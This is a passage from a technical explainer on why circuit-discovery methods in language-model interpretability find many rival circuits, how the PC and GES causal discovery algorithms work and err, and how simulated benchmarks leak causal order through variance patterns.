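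The researchers then repeated the search until they had 20 IOI circuits, with an average accuracy of 99.6%. Of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 11 appeared in all 20. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the searches are not converging on a common core. But 20 random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no edge common to all 20, so 11 is a lot. The researchers also found that a core of 11 shared edges could do the task alone with over 90% accuracy. These results look more like a small common core plus other edges that are interchangeable.

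They searched within this core and found a circuit of three edges that was still 86.7% accurate. It runs from the input to the first MLP, then to head 7 in layer 10 (counting from zero), and then to the output. When they banned all three edges, DiscoGP could no longer find a circuit with more than 80% accuracy.

Chen and colleagues avoided the three edges by splitting the task into two halves, one with prompts where the correct name is mentioned first and one where it is mentioned second. Searching on each half separately produced sparse, accurate circuits without any of the three edges. They conclude that no edge is essential, but each half is an easier task, because a circuit can succeed by always choosing the name in the same position. Similarly, *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, circuits found on an equal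 mixture of two tasks were faithful to both, but circuits found on one task alone were not. The circuits for the two halves may therefore be solutions to different problems.

Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left accuracy above 99%, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. This is strange because the edges form a single path, so removing one should already block it, and removing a second should make little further difference. Chen and colleagues do not explain this result, so it only weakly supports their claim that each edge is dispensable.

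### Do other search methods have the same problem?

Chen and colleagues also tested three other methods by changing details that should not matter:

| Method | What they changed | Result on IOI |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | The order of heads within each layer | 174 edges in every circuit, out of 608 found in any |
| EAP | The names in the prompts | Overlap fell as the circuits grew |
| Edge Pruning, matching all of the model's predictions | The random seed | At least 34% overlap between any two circuits |
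| Edge Pruning, matching only the task answer | The random seed | As little as 6.4% overlap |

The ACDC figures are for ablation with values from corrupted prompts. EAP's circuits performed poorly, so their instability is less informative. The most informative comparison is between the two versions of Edge Pruning, which suggests that much of the freedom in choosing a circuit comes from setting too weak a criterion. Many subgraphs can rank one name above another, including some that can't reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next token.

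The paper also gives a mathematical argument that rival circuits should be common. The argument relies on the assumption that each edge makes its own contribution to the logits and a circuit's effect is roughly the sum of its edges' contributions. If there are more possible circuits than distinguishable outputs, at least two circuits must have nearly the same output.

The experiments are much stronger evidence than the theorem. The theorem's proof counts one edge for each head and MLP, which gives GPT-2 small 12 × 13 = 156 edges and fewer than 2¹⁵⁶ circuits of any given size. The number of distinguishable outputs grows exponentially with the number of prompts, and the proof's bound on it is at least 2¹⁵⁶ with 156 prompts, so the argument no longer guarantees a match with that many prompts or more. The proof also shows only that two circuits agree with each other, and relies on a separate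 assumption that they agree with the full model.

### Does a trained mask find a computation or create one?

A mask that scores well may isolate a computation that the model normally performs, or it may create a new one from the model's parts. Optimising the mask's score does not favour the first outcome.

The three-edge circuit may well be a new computation. Wang and colleagues' original study of the IOI task found that head 7 in layer 10 is a "negative name mover", which lowers the score of whichever name it attends to. In the full model, it attends mainly to the correct name and so lowers that name's score. The three-edge circuit cuts off the inputs that determine where the head attends, which should make it attend equally to every token. The repeated name would then lose more because it appears twice, leaving the correct name ahead. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation, but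 if it is right, the circuit gets its answers from a head that makes the full model's answers worse.

*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) also gives evidence that masks can find real computations. It tested Edge Pruning on two transformers whose correct circuits were known in advance, because they were made with Tracr, a compiler that turns a program into network weights. Edge Pruning recovered both circuits perfectly. However, unlike a compiled network, which contains little besides its program, GPT-2 contains much unrelated machinery that an optimiser could repurpose.

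A more direct control would be to run the search on a network that has no learned circuit to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al.) recommends applying each method to the same architecture with random weights. It also suggests randomising only some of the layers, or using a partly trained model, to see what a result depends on. If the overlap penalty also produced accurate IOI circuits in a random GPT-2, its success in the trained model would be much weaker evidence about how that model works. Chen and colleagues did not report this control.

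They removed each circuit from the trained model and tested what was left. Accuracy fell to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names, so the model depends on at least some of the removed edges. But the search had explicitly rewarded circuits whose removal would have this effect, and a few essential edges among a thousand might be enough to cause it.

### 75 circuits for one copying task

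*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) suggests a less dramatic interpretation of rival circuits. The paper studies a copying task in five Pythia models, open language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. A prompt has the form "A B C D … A B C", and the model should continue it with "D". Each prompt uses random words that are about equally common in Pythia's training data. The rule is the same for rare and common words, so there is no obvious reason for a model to need different mechanisms for them.

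The researchers ran ACDC on each of the five models, using four word-frequency bands and a mixed control. They ran each condition three times, sampling new words each time, which produced 75 circuits. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5% of their combined edges on average, compared with 36.6% for circuits from different bands. Word frequency made a small but statistically reliable difference, but most of the variation appeared even when the band stayed the same.

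#### Transfer between bands

If the circuits were specialised, each should have worked best on the words it came from. In the largest model, average accuracy was 88% on a circuit's own band and 86% on the others. Bayat Makou and colleagues also measured how much accuracy rose when they added a band's specific edges to a core shared by all the circuits. They defined transfer efficiency as

average gain on the other bands / gain on the circuit's own band

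A value of 1 means the edges help all bands equally. The values ranged from 0.81 in the smallest model to 0.97 in the largest.

The paper says the test added only edges found in a single band, but the test may have added every edge outside the shared core. The gains match the entire gap between the core and the full circuits in all five models, and the paper reports elsewhere that single-band edges contribute almost nothing to closing this gap. If the test added every edge outside the core, it still shows that whole circuits transfer well, but it provides less evidence about the edges unique to each band.

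Transfer also depended on direction. In the largest model, circuits from rarer words were 92.1% accurate on common words, but circuits from common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger. That seems plausible, because on a second task, subject-verb agreement, rare words did not consistently produce larger circuits, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. The other main results held on that task, with transfer efficiencies of 0.94 to 0.99 in the three bands with matched word lengths.

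#### The shared core

Edges that appeared in all five conditions were not enough to do the copying task well, recovering only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in the largest model. But edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model except the smallest.

Previous-token heads and induction heads were unusually common in the strict core of the larger models, as one would expect. Previous-token heads record which word came before each word, and induction heads use this record to find an earlier occurrence of a sequence and copy what followed. Researchers had identified this two-step method of copying before the study, so finding these heads in the core is better evidence for a common mechanism than overlap alone.

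#### Edges or whole nodes

How good a circuit looks depends heavily on what researchers leave running when they test it. Suppose a head has 100 outgoing edges and the circuit includes one of them. Edge-level evaluation keeps only that edge, but source-level evaluation keeps all 100 because the head is the source of at least one selected edge. For the strict core of the largest model, switching from edge-level to source-level evaluation raised accuracy by 85 percentage points. The smallest increase in any model was 22 points.

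Source-level scores can therefore give a circuit credit for edges it does not contain. Two circuits that use the same heads in different ways will also look almost identical. Chen and colleagues' two IOI circuits share 64% of their nodes but only 4.1% of their edges, so they would look much more similar when scored by source than by edge.

#### Could these tests have detected two mechanisms?

Bayat Makou and colleagues also swapped the models' internal activations between prompts from different frequency bands. In all but the smallest model, the output followed the swapped activation at least 94% of the time, and whether the two prompts came from the same band made almost no difference. However, these figures are for the layers where swapping worked best, mostly near the end of the model, where the activation may already contain the answer. Two mechanisms that reached the answer by different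 steps could both pass this test if they represented it in the same way.

Their positive control is more convincing. They trained small transformers to either copy a word from earlier in the prompt or look up the answer in a memorised table, depending on the prompt's first token. In six of the ten models, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and lookup on MLPs. They then ran their usual tests on these six models. Circuits for the same rule had 79% overlap and transferred almost perfectly, while circuits for different rules had 21% overlap, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

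This shows that the transfer test can detect two mechanisms when different prompts use different ones. Chen and colleagues instead propose that several mechanisms all operate on the same prompts. Each would work on every prompt, so each would easily pass the transfer test. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that their results are also compatible with a model that has multiple independent pathways, and that finding out whether it does would require ablating several circuits.

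### Many mechanisms or many drawings of one

Low overlap doesn't show which of these readings is correct. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared circuits made of heads and MLPs for six tasks in five models. Circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task overlapped by 23%, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%. If overlap measured shared mechanisms, circuits for the same task should have overlapped more than circuits for different tasks.

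A single mechanism can also produce circuits that don't overlap. Suppose 100 edges each add 1 to the score of the correct name, and the model answers correctly whenever the total is at least 10. With everything else set to zero, any ten of these edges make a perfect circuit, so a search could find ten separate circuits. The model would still have only one mechanism, adding up the contributions. By contrast, a model with two real mechanisms would have two complete routes to the answer, each of which could work without the other.

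Ablating edges in the otherwise intact model could separate these possibilities. Take two circuits, A and B, and leave any edges that they share in place. Then compare the effect of removing all of A's own edges with the effect of removing a random half of A's and a random half of B's:

| Edges removed | If A and B are separate mechanisms | If A and B are drawings of one mechanism |
|---|---|---|
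| All of A's own edges | The model still does the task, using B | Some loss of performance, or none |
| Half of A's and half of B's | The model fails, because both routes are broken | About the same loss as in the first row |

For Chen and colleagues' two IOI circuits, each cut would remove about 1,100 edges, so the damage would be similar. Because some edges matter more than others, the researchers would need to repeat the mixed cut with different random halves. They would also need to try removing B's own edges instead of A's. If the model could still perform the task after losing either circuit alone, but not after the mixed cut, that would be good evidence for two routes. The two routes could still be copies of the same algorithm, so the researchers would also need to compare their intermediate steps.

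The closest existing evidence is a test in which Chen and colleagues removed one whole circuit. The model could no longer do the task, even though 1,193 of the other circuit's 1,289 edges remained. This counts against the idea that the other circuit is an independent mechanism, but that circuit may need the 96 shared edges that were also removed.

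## How does causal discovery compare PC, GES and their rivals?

Researchers usually use causal discovery when they cannot run the experiments that would show which variables cause which, so they work from observational data. Several causal graphs usually fit such data equally well, and researchers can identify exactly which graphs no amount of observational data can distinguish.

PC and GES are two of the most widely used causal discovery algorithms. PC, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, starts with every possible edge and removes edges, while GES (Greedy Equivalence Search) starts with none and adds them.

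### What a causal graph claims

In a causal graph, each node is a variable, and an arrow from X to Y means that X directly causes Y. In experimental terms, if someone holds every other variable fixed and forces X to vary, Y will vary too, but forcing Y to vary will not affect X (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019, *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*). PC and GES also assume that no path of arrows leads back to its starting point.

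Suppose X is random, Y equals X plus random noise, and Z equals Y plus more noise, so the graph is the chain X → Y → Z. If X and both noise terms have a variance of 1, the correlation between X and Z is 0.58. But among cases with the same value of Y, knowing X does not help predict Z. Statisticians say X and Z are independent given Y.

PC and GES rely on three assumptions to get from independences like this one to a graph:

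- Markov condition: given its parents (its direct causes), a variable is independent of everything except its own direct and indirect effects. In the chain, Z is independent of X given Y.
- Causal faithfulness condition: the data contain no independences apart from those that follow from the Markov condition. This is unrelated to circuit faithfulness.
- No hidden common causes: if two variables share a cause, that cause is also in the data.

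Even when all three hold, the data may not reveal which way the arrows point. The chain X → Y → Z implies that the probability of any combination of values is p(x) · p(y|x) · p(z|y). Since p(x) · p(y|x) equals p(y) · p(x|y), this is the same as

p(y) · p(x|y) · p(z|y)

which is the formula for the fork X ← Y → Z. Any data that a chain can produce, a fork can produce too.

In a collider, X → Y ← Z, the two causes X and Z are independent, but accounting for their common effect Y makes them dependent. This is the reverse of a chain or fork, where accounting for the middle variable makes the ends independent. For example, a flat battery and an empty tank are unrelated, but either can stop a car from starting. If the car won't start and the tank turns out to be full, a flat battery becomes more likely.

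Graphs that imply the same independences form a Markov equivalence class. *Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning* (Colombo and Maathuis, 2012) explains that two graphs in the same class have the same edges, ignoring direction, and the same colliders, counting only those whose two causes are not joined by an edge. PC and GES try to find the right class. In their output, an edge has an arrowhead only if it points the same way in every graph in the class.

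### How PC removes edges

Glymour and colleagues illustrate PC with a four-variable graph, relabelled here as A → C ← B with a further arrow C → D. The algorithm goes through these steps:

1. Connect all six pairs of variables with undirected edges.
2. Test whether each pair is independent. A and B are, so delete the edge between them.
3. Test each remaining pair again, given one neighbouring variable. A and D are independent given C, and so are B and D, so delete both edges.
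4. Repeat with larger sets of neighbours until there are none left to try. Here this removes nothing more, leaving A – C, B – C and C – D.
5. Look for colliders. A and B both connect to C but not to each other, and PC separated them without using C. If C were the middle of a chain or fork, they would have been dependent at that point. So C must be a collider, and the edges become A → C ← B.
6. Work out the remaining directions. If D caused C, then A → C ← D would be another collider, but A and D were independent only given C. The last arrow must therefore be C → D.

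PC's last step uses two further rules to direct edges without creating loops or new colliders. For the three-variable chain, PC would find no collider and leave both edges undirected.

PC saves time by using only a pair's current neighbours as conditioning variables. If the true graph has no edge between two variables, conditioning on the parents of one of them always separates the pair. Those parents are still among the neighbours as long as PC has made no mistakes.

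PC returns the correct class if it has perfect information about independence. In practice, it treats two variables as independent when a statistical test finds no significant dependence. Kalisch and Bühlmann (2008) proved in *Estimating high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with the PC-algorithm* that PC still converges to the correct class for sparse graphs with Gaussian (bell-curve) data, even if the number of variables grows much faster than the number of samples.

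### How GES searches by score

GES gives each graph a score and looks for the highest one. It can't simply try them all, because, as Chickering and Meek (2002) note, their number grows super-exponentially with the number of variables. Ten variables already allow about four quintillion graphs. The usual score is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Nazaret and Blei (2025), in *Extremely Greedy Equivalence Search*, write in a form equivalent to

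score = log-likelihood of the data − ½ · log(n) · number of edges

where n is the number of samples. The log-likelihood measures how well the graph fits the data. For linear relationships with Gaussian noise, an extra edge improves it by about nρ²/2, where ρ is the correlation that remains between the two variables after accounting for the other parents. The edge therefore raises the score only if ρ² is greater than log(n)/n. With 1,000 samples, ρ has to be at least 0.083, and with 10,000 samples, at least 0.03.

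In the forward phase, GES repeatedly makes the edge addition that raises the score most. With 1,000 samples from the chain above, it would first connect Y and Z, raising the score by about 546, then connect X and Y, raising it by another 343. Connecting X and Z would now barely improve the fit and would incur a penalty of 3.5, so GES would normally stop. In the backward phase, it deletes edges as long as this raises the score, which removes edges that seemed useful early on but became redundant. Each move goes from one equivalence class to another, so GES doesn't compare graphs that always have the same score.

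Chickering (2002) proved in *Optimal Structure Identification With Greedy Search* that the two-phase search used by GES finds the correct equivalence class when there is enough data. With limited data, the search can get stuck. Nazaret and Blei ran GES on 90 simulated datasets and found that the true graph consistently scored better than the one GES returned, so the problem was the search rather than the score. GES had added too many edges, especially when the true graph was dense, and the backward phase had not removed them.

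*Less Greedy Equivalence Search* (Ejaz and Bareinboim, 2025) shows how GES can add a wrong edge. In one four-variable example, an addition connecting two variables that have no edge in the true graph scored higher than a competing addition in 31 of 100 simulated datasets. Ejaz and Bareinboim's version of GES avoids connecting a pair once the scores suggest that the two variables are independent given some others. Nazaret and Blei's version makes any useful deletion before it considers adding another edge. Both versions keep the large-sample guarantee and were more accurate than GES in simulations.

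### Two ways to count mistakes

When researchers know the true graph, usually because they simulated the data from it, they can measure an algorithm's error with the structural Hamming distance (SHD). SHD counts the pairs of variables whose connection is wrong, so a missing edge, an extra edge and a reversed arrow each count as one mistake.

Peters and Bühlmann (2013), in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*, proposed counting wrong predictions instead. Suppose someone sets X to the value x. A graph predicts what will happen to Z by comparing cases that have the same values for X's parents:

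p(z | do(x)) = Σ p(z | x, parents of X) · p(parents of X)

Here do(x) means X was set to x from outside, and the sum runs over all values of the parents. If Z is a parent of X in the graph, the prediction is that Z won't change. The structural intervention distance (SID) is the number of ordered pairs of variables for which the estimated graph can give a different prediction from the true graph.

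With three variables there are six ordered pairs. Suppose the truth is the chain X → Y → Z, with the same equations as before. One algorithm adds an edge X → Z. Another reverses the first arrow, giving X ← Y → Z. Each has made one mistake, so both have an SHD of 1. The table shows how much each graph predicts that the second variable will change when someone raises the first by 1:

| Effect | Truth | With X → Z added | With X → Y reversed |
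|---|---|---|---|
| X on Y | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| X on Z | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Y on X | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Y on Z | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Z on X | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z on Y | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The graph with the extra edge has an SID of 0. It allows a direct effect of X on Z, but this effect is zero in the data. It also makes X a parent of Z, so it correctly implies that changing Z will not affect X.

The reversed graph has an SID of 3 because three of its six predictions are wrong. It makes Y a cause of X, so it predicts that changing X will not affect Y. Using it to predict the effect of X on Z means comparing cases with the same value of Y, which blocks the only route by which X affects Z. It also treats the correlation between X and Y as an effect of Y on X. The other three predictions are right because the arrow from Y to Z is correct and Z affects nothing in either graph.

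But the reversed graph is a fork, so it is Markov equivalent to the truth and no amount of observational data could have ruled it out. PC's correct output for this example is X – Y – Z with no arrowheads, which represents three graphs: the true chain X → Y → Z, the fork X ← Y → Z and the backwards chain X ← Y ← Z. Their SIDs are 0, 3 and 6 respectively. Peters and Bühlmann therefore report a range of SIDs for each equivalence class, and the range for PC's correct output here runs from 0, a perfect score, to 6, the worst possible.

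SID penalizes extra edges very little. It is zero whenever the estimated graph contains every true arrow, even if the graph also connects all the remaining pairs of variables. Peters and Bühlmann suggest also reporting the difference in the number of edges. But a single mistake can affect up to 2(p − 1) predictions, where p is the number of variables.

### Which algorithm wins?

The two distances can rank the same algorithms differently. Peters and Bühlmann simulated 100 sparse graphs with 40 variables and drew 100 samples from each. The average distances from the true graph were:

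| Method | SHD | SID |
|---|---|---|
| PC | 22.6 | 91.3 to 124.2 |
| GES | 45.4 | 58.9 to 65.9 |
| Greedy search that assumes equal noise variances | 43.7 | 37.2 |
| Random guessing | 377.9 | 119.1 |

PC had half as many wrong edges (SHD) as GES but made more wrong predictions (SID), and in the worst case it did no better than random guessing. The true graphs had about 30 edges on average, so an algorithm that returned no edges would have had an SHD of about 30, better than GES. When data are scarce, SHD favours algorithms that return few edges, while SID doesn't penalise the extra edges that GES tends to add. The third method had the lowest SID because its assumption about the noise was true in this simulation, which let it identify every arrow's direction.

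Ejaz and Bareinboim, using SHD alone, got the opposite result. PC was less accurate than GES with 10,000 samples and graphs of up to 150 variables. They also used stronger causal effects and measured the distance between equivalence classes, so a reversed arrow that didn't change the class did not add to the distance. Neither study shows that one algorithm is better in general.

Algorithms with a large-sample guarantee do not always outperform those without one. Max-min hill-climbing, which first finds the undirected edges and then orients them with a score-based search, has no such guarantee, but Tsamardinos, Brown and Aliferis (2006) found that it outperformed both PC and GES on average. NoTears, which replaces the step-by-step search with continuous optimisation, also lacks a guarantee and did much worse than the others in Ejaz and Bareinboim's tests. All these comparisons used simulated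 data, which can favour some algorithms for reasons unrelated to causation, so researchers have also used data from real interventions.

### Paths that cancel

The causal faithfulness condition fails when two effects cancel. Let Y = cX and Z = aX + bY, with independent noise added to each. X affects Z directly with strength a and through Y with strength bc, so its total effect is a + bc. If a = −1 and b = c = 1, the total effect is zero, so X and Z are independent even though X causes Z through two paths.

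PC deletes the edge between X and Z in its first round of tests. Because it separated them without conditioning on Y, it marks Y as a collider and orients the edge from Z to Y, which is backwards. GES makes the same mistake because the collider graph fits the data as well as the true graph with one edge fewer, which gives it a better score. With more data, both algorithms would return the wrong graph more consistently.

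Exact cancellation would be very unlikely if the strengths were arbitrary, but some systems are designed to produce it. A good thermostat turns up the heating when it gets colder outside, which makes the indoor temperature almost independent of the outdoor temperature.

Near-cancellation is much more common than exact cancellation, and with limited data it can be just as harmful. In *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013) simulated random graphs with effect strengths between −1 and 1. They checked whether any correlation that should have been nonzero, with or without conditioning on other variables, fell below a threshold. In graphs with ten variables and about two neighbours per variable, at least one did in nearly all graphs with a threshold of 0.1, about 90% with 0.01 and about 70% with 0.001. Detecting a correlation of 0.01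 takes roughly 10,000 samples, and one of 0.001 takes about a million.

These figures somewhat overstate the problem for PC, because it doesn't need all of these correlations and many of the simulated effects were weak. But counting just the correlations that matter most to PC reduced the failure rate only slightly, and excluding weak effects helped in sparse graphs but made little difference in dense ones. Dense graphs have many paths between the same variables, so even strong effects can nearly cancel.

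### Errors that spread

PC never restores an edge it has deleted, so one early mistake can cause others. *Causal Discovery with False Positive Error Control* (Jahn, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with the arrows A → B, A → C, A → D, B → C and B → D. A's direct effects on C and D are cancelled by its effects through B, so PC deletes A – C and A – D. There is no true edge between C and D, but only a test that conditions on both A and B would reveal this. PC never runs that test because A is no longer a neighbour of C or D. Even with unlimited data, its output lacks two true edges and includes a false one, C – D.

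Jahn and colleagues' version of PC chooses its tests without relying on earlier deletions. When the evidence about a collider conflicts, it marks the directions as ambiguous. For linear relationships with Gaussian noise, and under a much weaker faithfulness assumption, they prove that the expected share of false discoveries is at most

(Δ + 1) · α + p

where Δ is the largest number of neighbours that any variable has, α is the significance level, and p is the probability that a preliminary step misses a relevant connection. With four neighbours and a significance level of 1%, the limit is 5% plus p. The cost is less definite output. In the example, the algorithm drops the false edge between C and D. It still misses the two true edges whose effects cancel out, and it leaves directions ambiguous because a different graph with its own cancellation would produce identical data.

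With real data, chance alone can cause early errors. Colombo and Maathuis ran PC on the activity of 5,361 genes in only 63 yeast samples, listing the genes in 25 random orders. Each run found roughly 5,000 edges. About 1,500 appeared in every run, but about 2,000 appeared in no more than half. The order of the genes has no biological meaning, but it determined which edges PC deleted first and therefore which tests it ran later. Colombo and Maathuis propose updating the lists of neighbours only at the end of each round of tests. This makes the undirected graph independent of the order, but it doesn't correct errors in the individual tests.

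Some errors produce no contradiction that an algorithm could detect. *On Different Notions of Redundancy in Conditional-Independence-Based Discovery of Graphical Models* (2025) describes a case in which a single test gives the wrong result and a graph other than the true one then fits every result.

### Hidden causes and unsuitable scores

A hidden common cause can make PC produce contradictory arrows. Suppose X causes Y, W causes Z, and a hidden variable U causes both Y and Z. Y and Z are then dependent, so PC connects them and gets X – Y – Z – W. X and Z are independent without conditioning on Y, so Y must be a collider, with an arrow from Z to Y. By the same reasoning, Z must be a collider, with an arrow from Y to Z. These arrows can't both be right if one of the two variables causes the other. FCI (Fast Causal Inference), an extension of PC, allows an edge to have arrowheads at both ends,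 which indicates a hidden common cause. But FCI can't detect the hidden cause this way if the data include only Y and Z.

Independence tests and scores also depend on assumptions about the form of the relationships. Suppose Y = X² and X is equally likely to be positive or negative. Y depends entirely on X, but their correlation is zero, so PC with a linear test and GES with a linear score would both miss the edge. *How PC-based Methods Err* (2025) lists such mismatches, unlucky samples and weak tests among the main causes of errors in PC. *Greedy equivalence search for nonparametric graphical models* (2024) notes that the original proof for GES covers certain families of distributions, including Gaussian ones, and that BIC is not well defined without a specific model of this kind.

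Linear GES with a Gaussian score still finds the equivalence class when the noise isn't Gaussian, but it doesn't use information that could have determined more of the arrows. The problem is more serious for methods that use a Gaussian score to choose between directions within a class. According to *On the pitfalls of Gaussian likelihood scoring for causal discovery* (2022), these methods can systematically choose the wrong direction when the noise isn't Gaussian and the true relationship is linear or nearly so.

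### What carries over to neural networks

Circuit searches share some of these weaknesses. ACDC, like PC, removes edges one at a time and never restores them, and its result can depend on the order in which it tests them. Like GES, methods that train a mask trade off fit against the number of edges and can miss the best solution.

The difference between SHD and SID also matters for circuits. The two IOI circuits that shared only 4.1% of their edges are far apart by an SHD-like measure. A measure more like SID would count how often the two circuits predict different effects for the same intervention, but it would need a separate penalty for size because the entire network would get a perfect score.

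Much of the difficulty of causal discovery is absent in a neural network, because the wiring is known and the order of the layers gives the direction of every edge. Uhler and colleagues point out that in their three-variable example, knowing the order of the variables would remove the problem of faithfulness and leave only the question of whether each effect is zero. Researchers can also repeat any intervention on a network exactly. To distinguish a chain from a fork, they only need to change X and see whether Y changes.

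Interventions can still mislead. In the cancellation example, changing X has no effect on Z on average, because the two routes offset each other. Patching only the direct edge from X to Z reveals the direct effect. But patching single edges can miss redundancy, as in the earlier example of two heads that were each enough to produce the output. Training adjusts all of a network's weights together, so cancellation and redundancy need not be coincidences. In the IOI circuit, for example, the negative name movers partly offset the regular ones.

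Running PC on a network's activations would be a poor alternative. Once the input is fixed, every activation in an ordinary network is a constant. Any two activations are therefore independent given the input, even if one directly affects the other, which violates the causal faithfulness condition. Hidden common causes can also arise if researchers leave parts of the network out of their graph. For example, the original IOI circuit doesn't include the MLPs, so an MLP could affect two of the circuit's heads without appearing in the graph.

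The biggest difference is that causal discovery starts with a list of variables, such as the activity of particular genes. In a neural network, researchers have to choose the variables, and their choice can change the number of edges, as in the earlier example of two neurons and their sum and difference. SHD and SID are defined only for graphs with the same nodes, so they can compare two circuits made of attention heads, but not a circuit of neurons with a circuit of transcoder features.

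## Why did simulated graphs mislead causal discovery?

Most comparisons of causal discovery algorithms use simulated data, because real datasets with a known causal graph are scarce. In 2021, researchers showed that the usual way of simulating data leaves clues to the true graph, and that a very simple method could match some leading algorithms by using those clues.

### The usual simulation

Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, describe a typical setup (a DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a causal graph without loops):

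1. Draw a random graph with 10 to 50 variables. In an Erdős–Rényi graph, every pair of variables is equally likely to be connected. In a scale-free graph, a few variables have many connections.
2. Give each arrow a random weight between 0.5 and 2, or between −2 and −0.5.
3. Give each variable random noise with a standard deviation between 0.5 and 2.
4. Generate 1,000 samples, computing each variable as the weighted sum of its direct causes plus its noise.

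The researchers then run each algorithm on the samples and score the graph it returns, usually by SHD or SID.

### Variance grows along the arrows

Take the chain X → Y → Z, where Y = X + noise and Z = 2Y + noise. If X and both noise terms have a variance of 1, then

- variance of X = 1
- variance of Y = 1² · 1 + 1 = 2
- variance of Z = 2² · 2 + 1 = 9

Each variable's variance comes from its causes and its own noise. A weight smaller than 1 shrinks the part that comes from the causes, but two-thirds of the weights in the usual simulation are larger than 1. Sorting the three variables by variance therefore gives the causal order, even though the independences in the data can't distinguish this chain from its reverse.

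Reisach and colleagues defined varsortability as the share of directed paths that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance. All three paths in the chain do, so its varsortability is 1. A value of 0.5 means that variance gives no information about the order. Varsortability averaged more than 0.94 in their linear simulations and more than 0.71 in their nonlinear ones.

This matters for algorithms such as NoTears, which searches for the graph that leaves the smallest total squared error when each variable is predicted from its causes. With just X and Y, if the arrow runs from X to Y, nothing predicts X, so its error is its full variance of 1. The error for Y is its noise, also 1, and the total is 2. If the arrow runs from Y to X, the errors are 2 for Y and 0.5 for X, for a total of 2.5. NoTears would return the first graph, which is correct.

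Recording X in millimetres instead of centimetres multiplies its variance by 100. The totals become 101 for X → Y and 52 for Y → X, so the wrong graph now scores better, although the causal relationship hasn't changed.

### A baseline that only sorts

Reisach and colleagues wrote a baseline called sortnregress to find out how much of the task they could solve using variance alone. It sorts the variables by variance, then regresses each one on all those before it. A penalty sets weak coefficients to zero, and the baseline treats the remaining ones as edges.

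On 50-variable graphs, sortnregress matched NoTears and a related algorithm called GOLEM. The researchers then standardised the data, rescaling every variable to a variance of 1. NoTears became far less accurate, and sortnregress did no better than the same regressions in a random order. Standardising should not affect PC or GES, because the correlations PC tests and the scores GES compares don't depend on the units. On the raw data, though, sorting by variance had done at least as well as both.

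On a real dataset of protein measurements, varsortability was only 0.57. No algorithm was clearly best there, and most did about as well as a random order or an empty graph.

The clue is still present in newer benchmarks. *Composable Causality* (2026) found a varsortability of 0.93 in a time-series benchmark. Sortnregress got an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.93 there, compared with 0.99 for DYNOTEARS, the time-series version of NoTears.

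### A clue that survives standardising

Standardising removes the differences in variance, but the correlations still reflect the process that produced those differences. In the chain above, the correlation is 0.71 between X and Y and 0.94 between Y and Z, whatever the units. Z follows its cause more closely because noise makes up only a ninth of its variance, compared with half of Y's. In a 2021 paper, Reisach and colleagues tested a rule that guesses the direction of a chain by assuming that correlations get stronger along it. On standardised data, the rule was right for 73% of three-variable chains and 97% of ten-variable chains, where guessing would give 50%.

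Reisach, Tami and colleagues (2023), in *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order*, extended this idea to whole graphs. They calculated each variable's R², the fraction of its variance that the other variables can predict. R²-sortability is varsortability with R² in place of variance. In the chain, R² is 0.5 for X, 0.9 for Y and 0.89 for Z. Sorting by R² puts X first but places Z before Y, because Y has neighbours on both sides to predict it. Two of the three paths are in the right order, so R²-sortability is 0.67.

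The clue can become stronger in longer chains. The researchers proved that R² approaches 1 along a chain if the average logarithm of the weights' absolute values is positive. This average is about 0.16 for weights between 0.5 and 2.

They then simulated 1,000 graphs with 20 variables and standardised all the data. On Erdős–Rényi graphs with R²-sortability close to 1, sorting by R² and then regressing, as before, beat PC and at least matched a fast version of GES. On scale-free graphs, it beat both at all but the lowest levels of R²-sortability. The scoring was generous to PC and GES, since the researchers gave the correct direction to any edge those methods left undirected.

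### Was variance the real explanation?

Ng, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *Structure Learning with Continuous Optimization*, doubted that high varsortability explained the success of NoTears. Their counterexample has the arrows A → B, A → C and B → C, and the variances of A, B and C are 0.5, 1.13 and 1.53. Varsortability is 1, so sorting the variables by variance finds the right order. But the true graph leaves a total squared error of 2, while the graph with B → C reversed leaves 1.92. NoTears returned the wrong graph in all 100 simulations, each with a million samples.

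Their alternative explanation is that minimising squared error works reliably only when all the noise terms have similar variances. In the chain X → Y → Z, every noise variance is 1. Standardising divides each noise variance by its variable's total variance, leaving 1, 1/2 and 1/9, so the largest is nine times the smallest. In simulated graphs with 50 variables and about 100 edges, this ratio averaged about 2,079. Variances this unequal would explain why NoTears fails on standardised data.

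Ng and colleagues also tested a version of GOLEM that allows unequal noise variances. With varsortability at 0.97, its average SHD was 120, compared with 50 for an empty graph, 1.6 for PC and 0.6 for the fast version of GES. This objection is weaker than it looks, because Reisach and colleagues had already found that this version does better on standardised data and suggested why high varsortability would mislead it.

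The counterexample shows that high varsortability is not enough for NoTears to succeed. But under either explanation, NoTears did well because the variables kept their simulated scale. Real measurements come in whatever units someone chose, so the benchmark results were a poor guide to performance on real data.

### Repairs and new clues

Several groups have tried to design simulations without these clues. Internally standardised models rescale each variable before computing its effects. The onion method, which Andrews and Kummerfeld adapted to causal graphs, draws the correlations directly instead of deriving them from randomly drawn weights.

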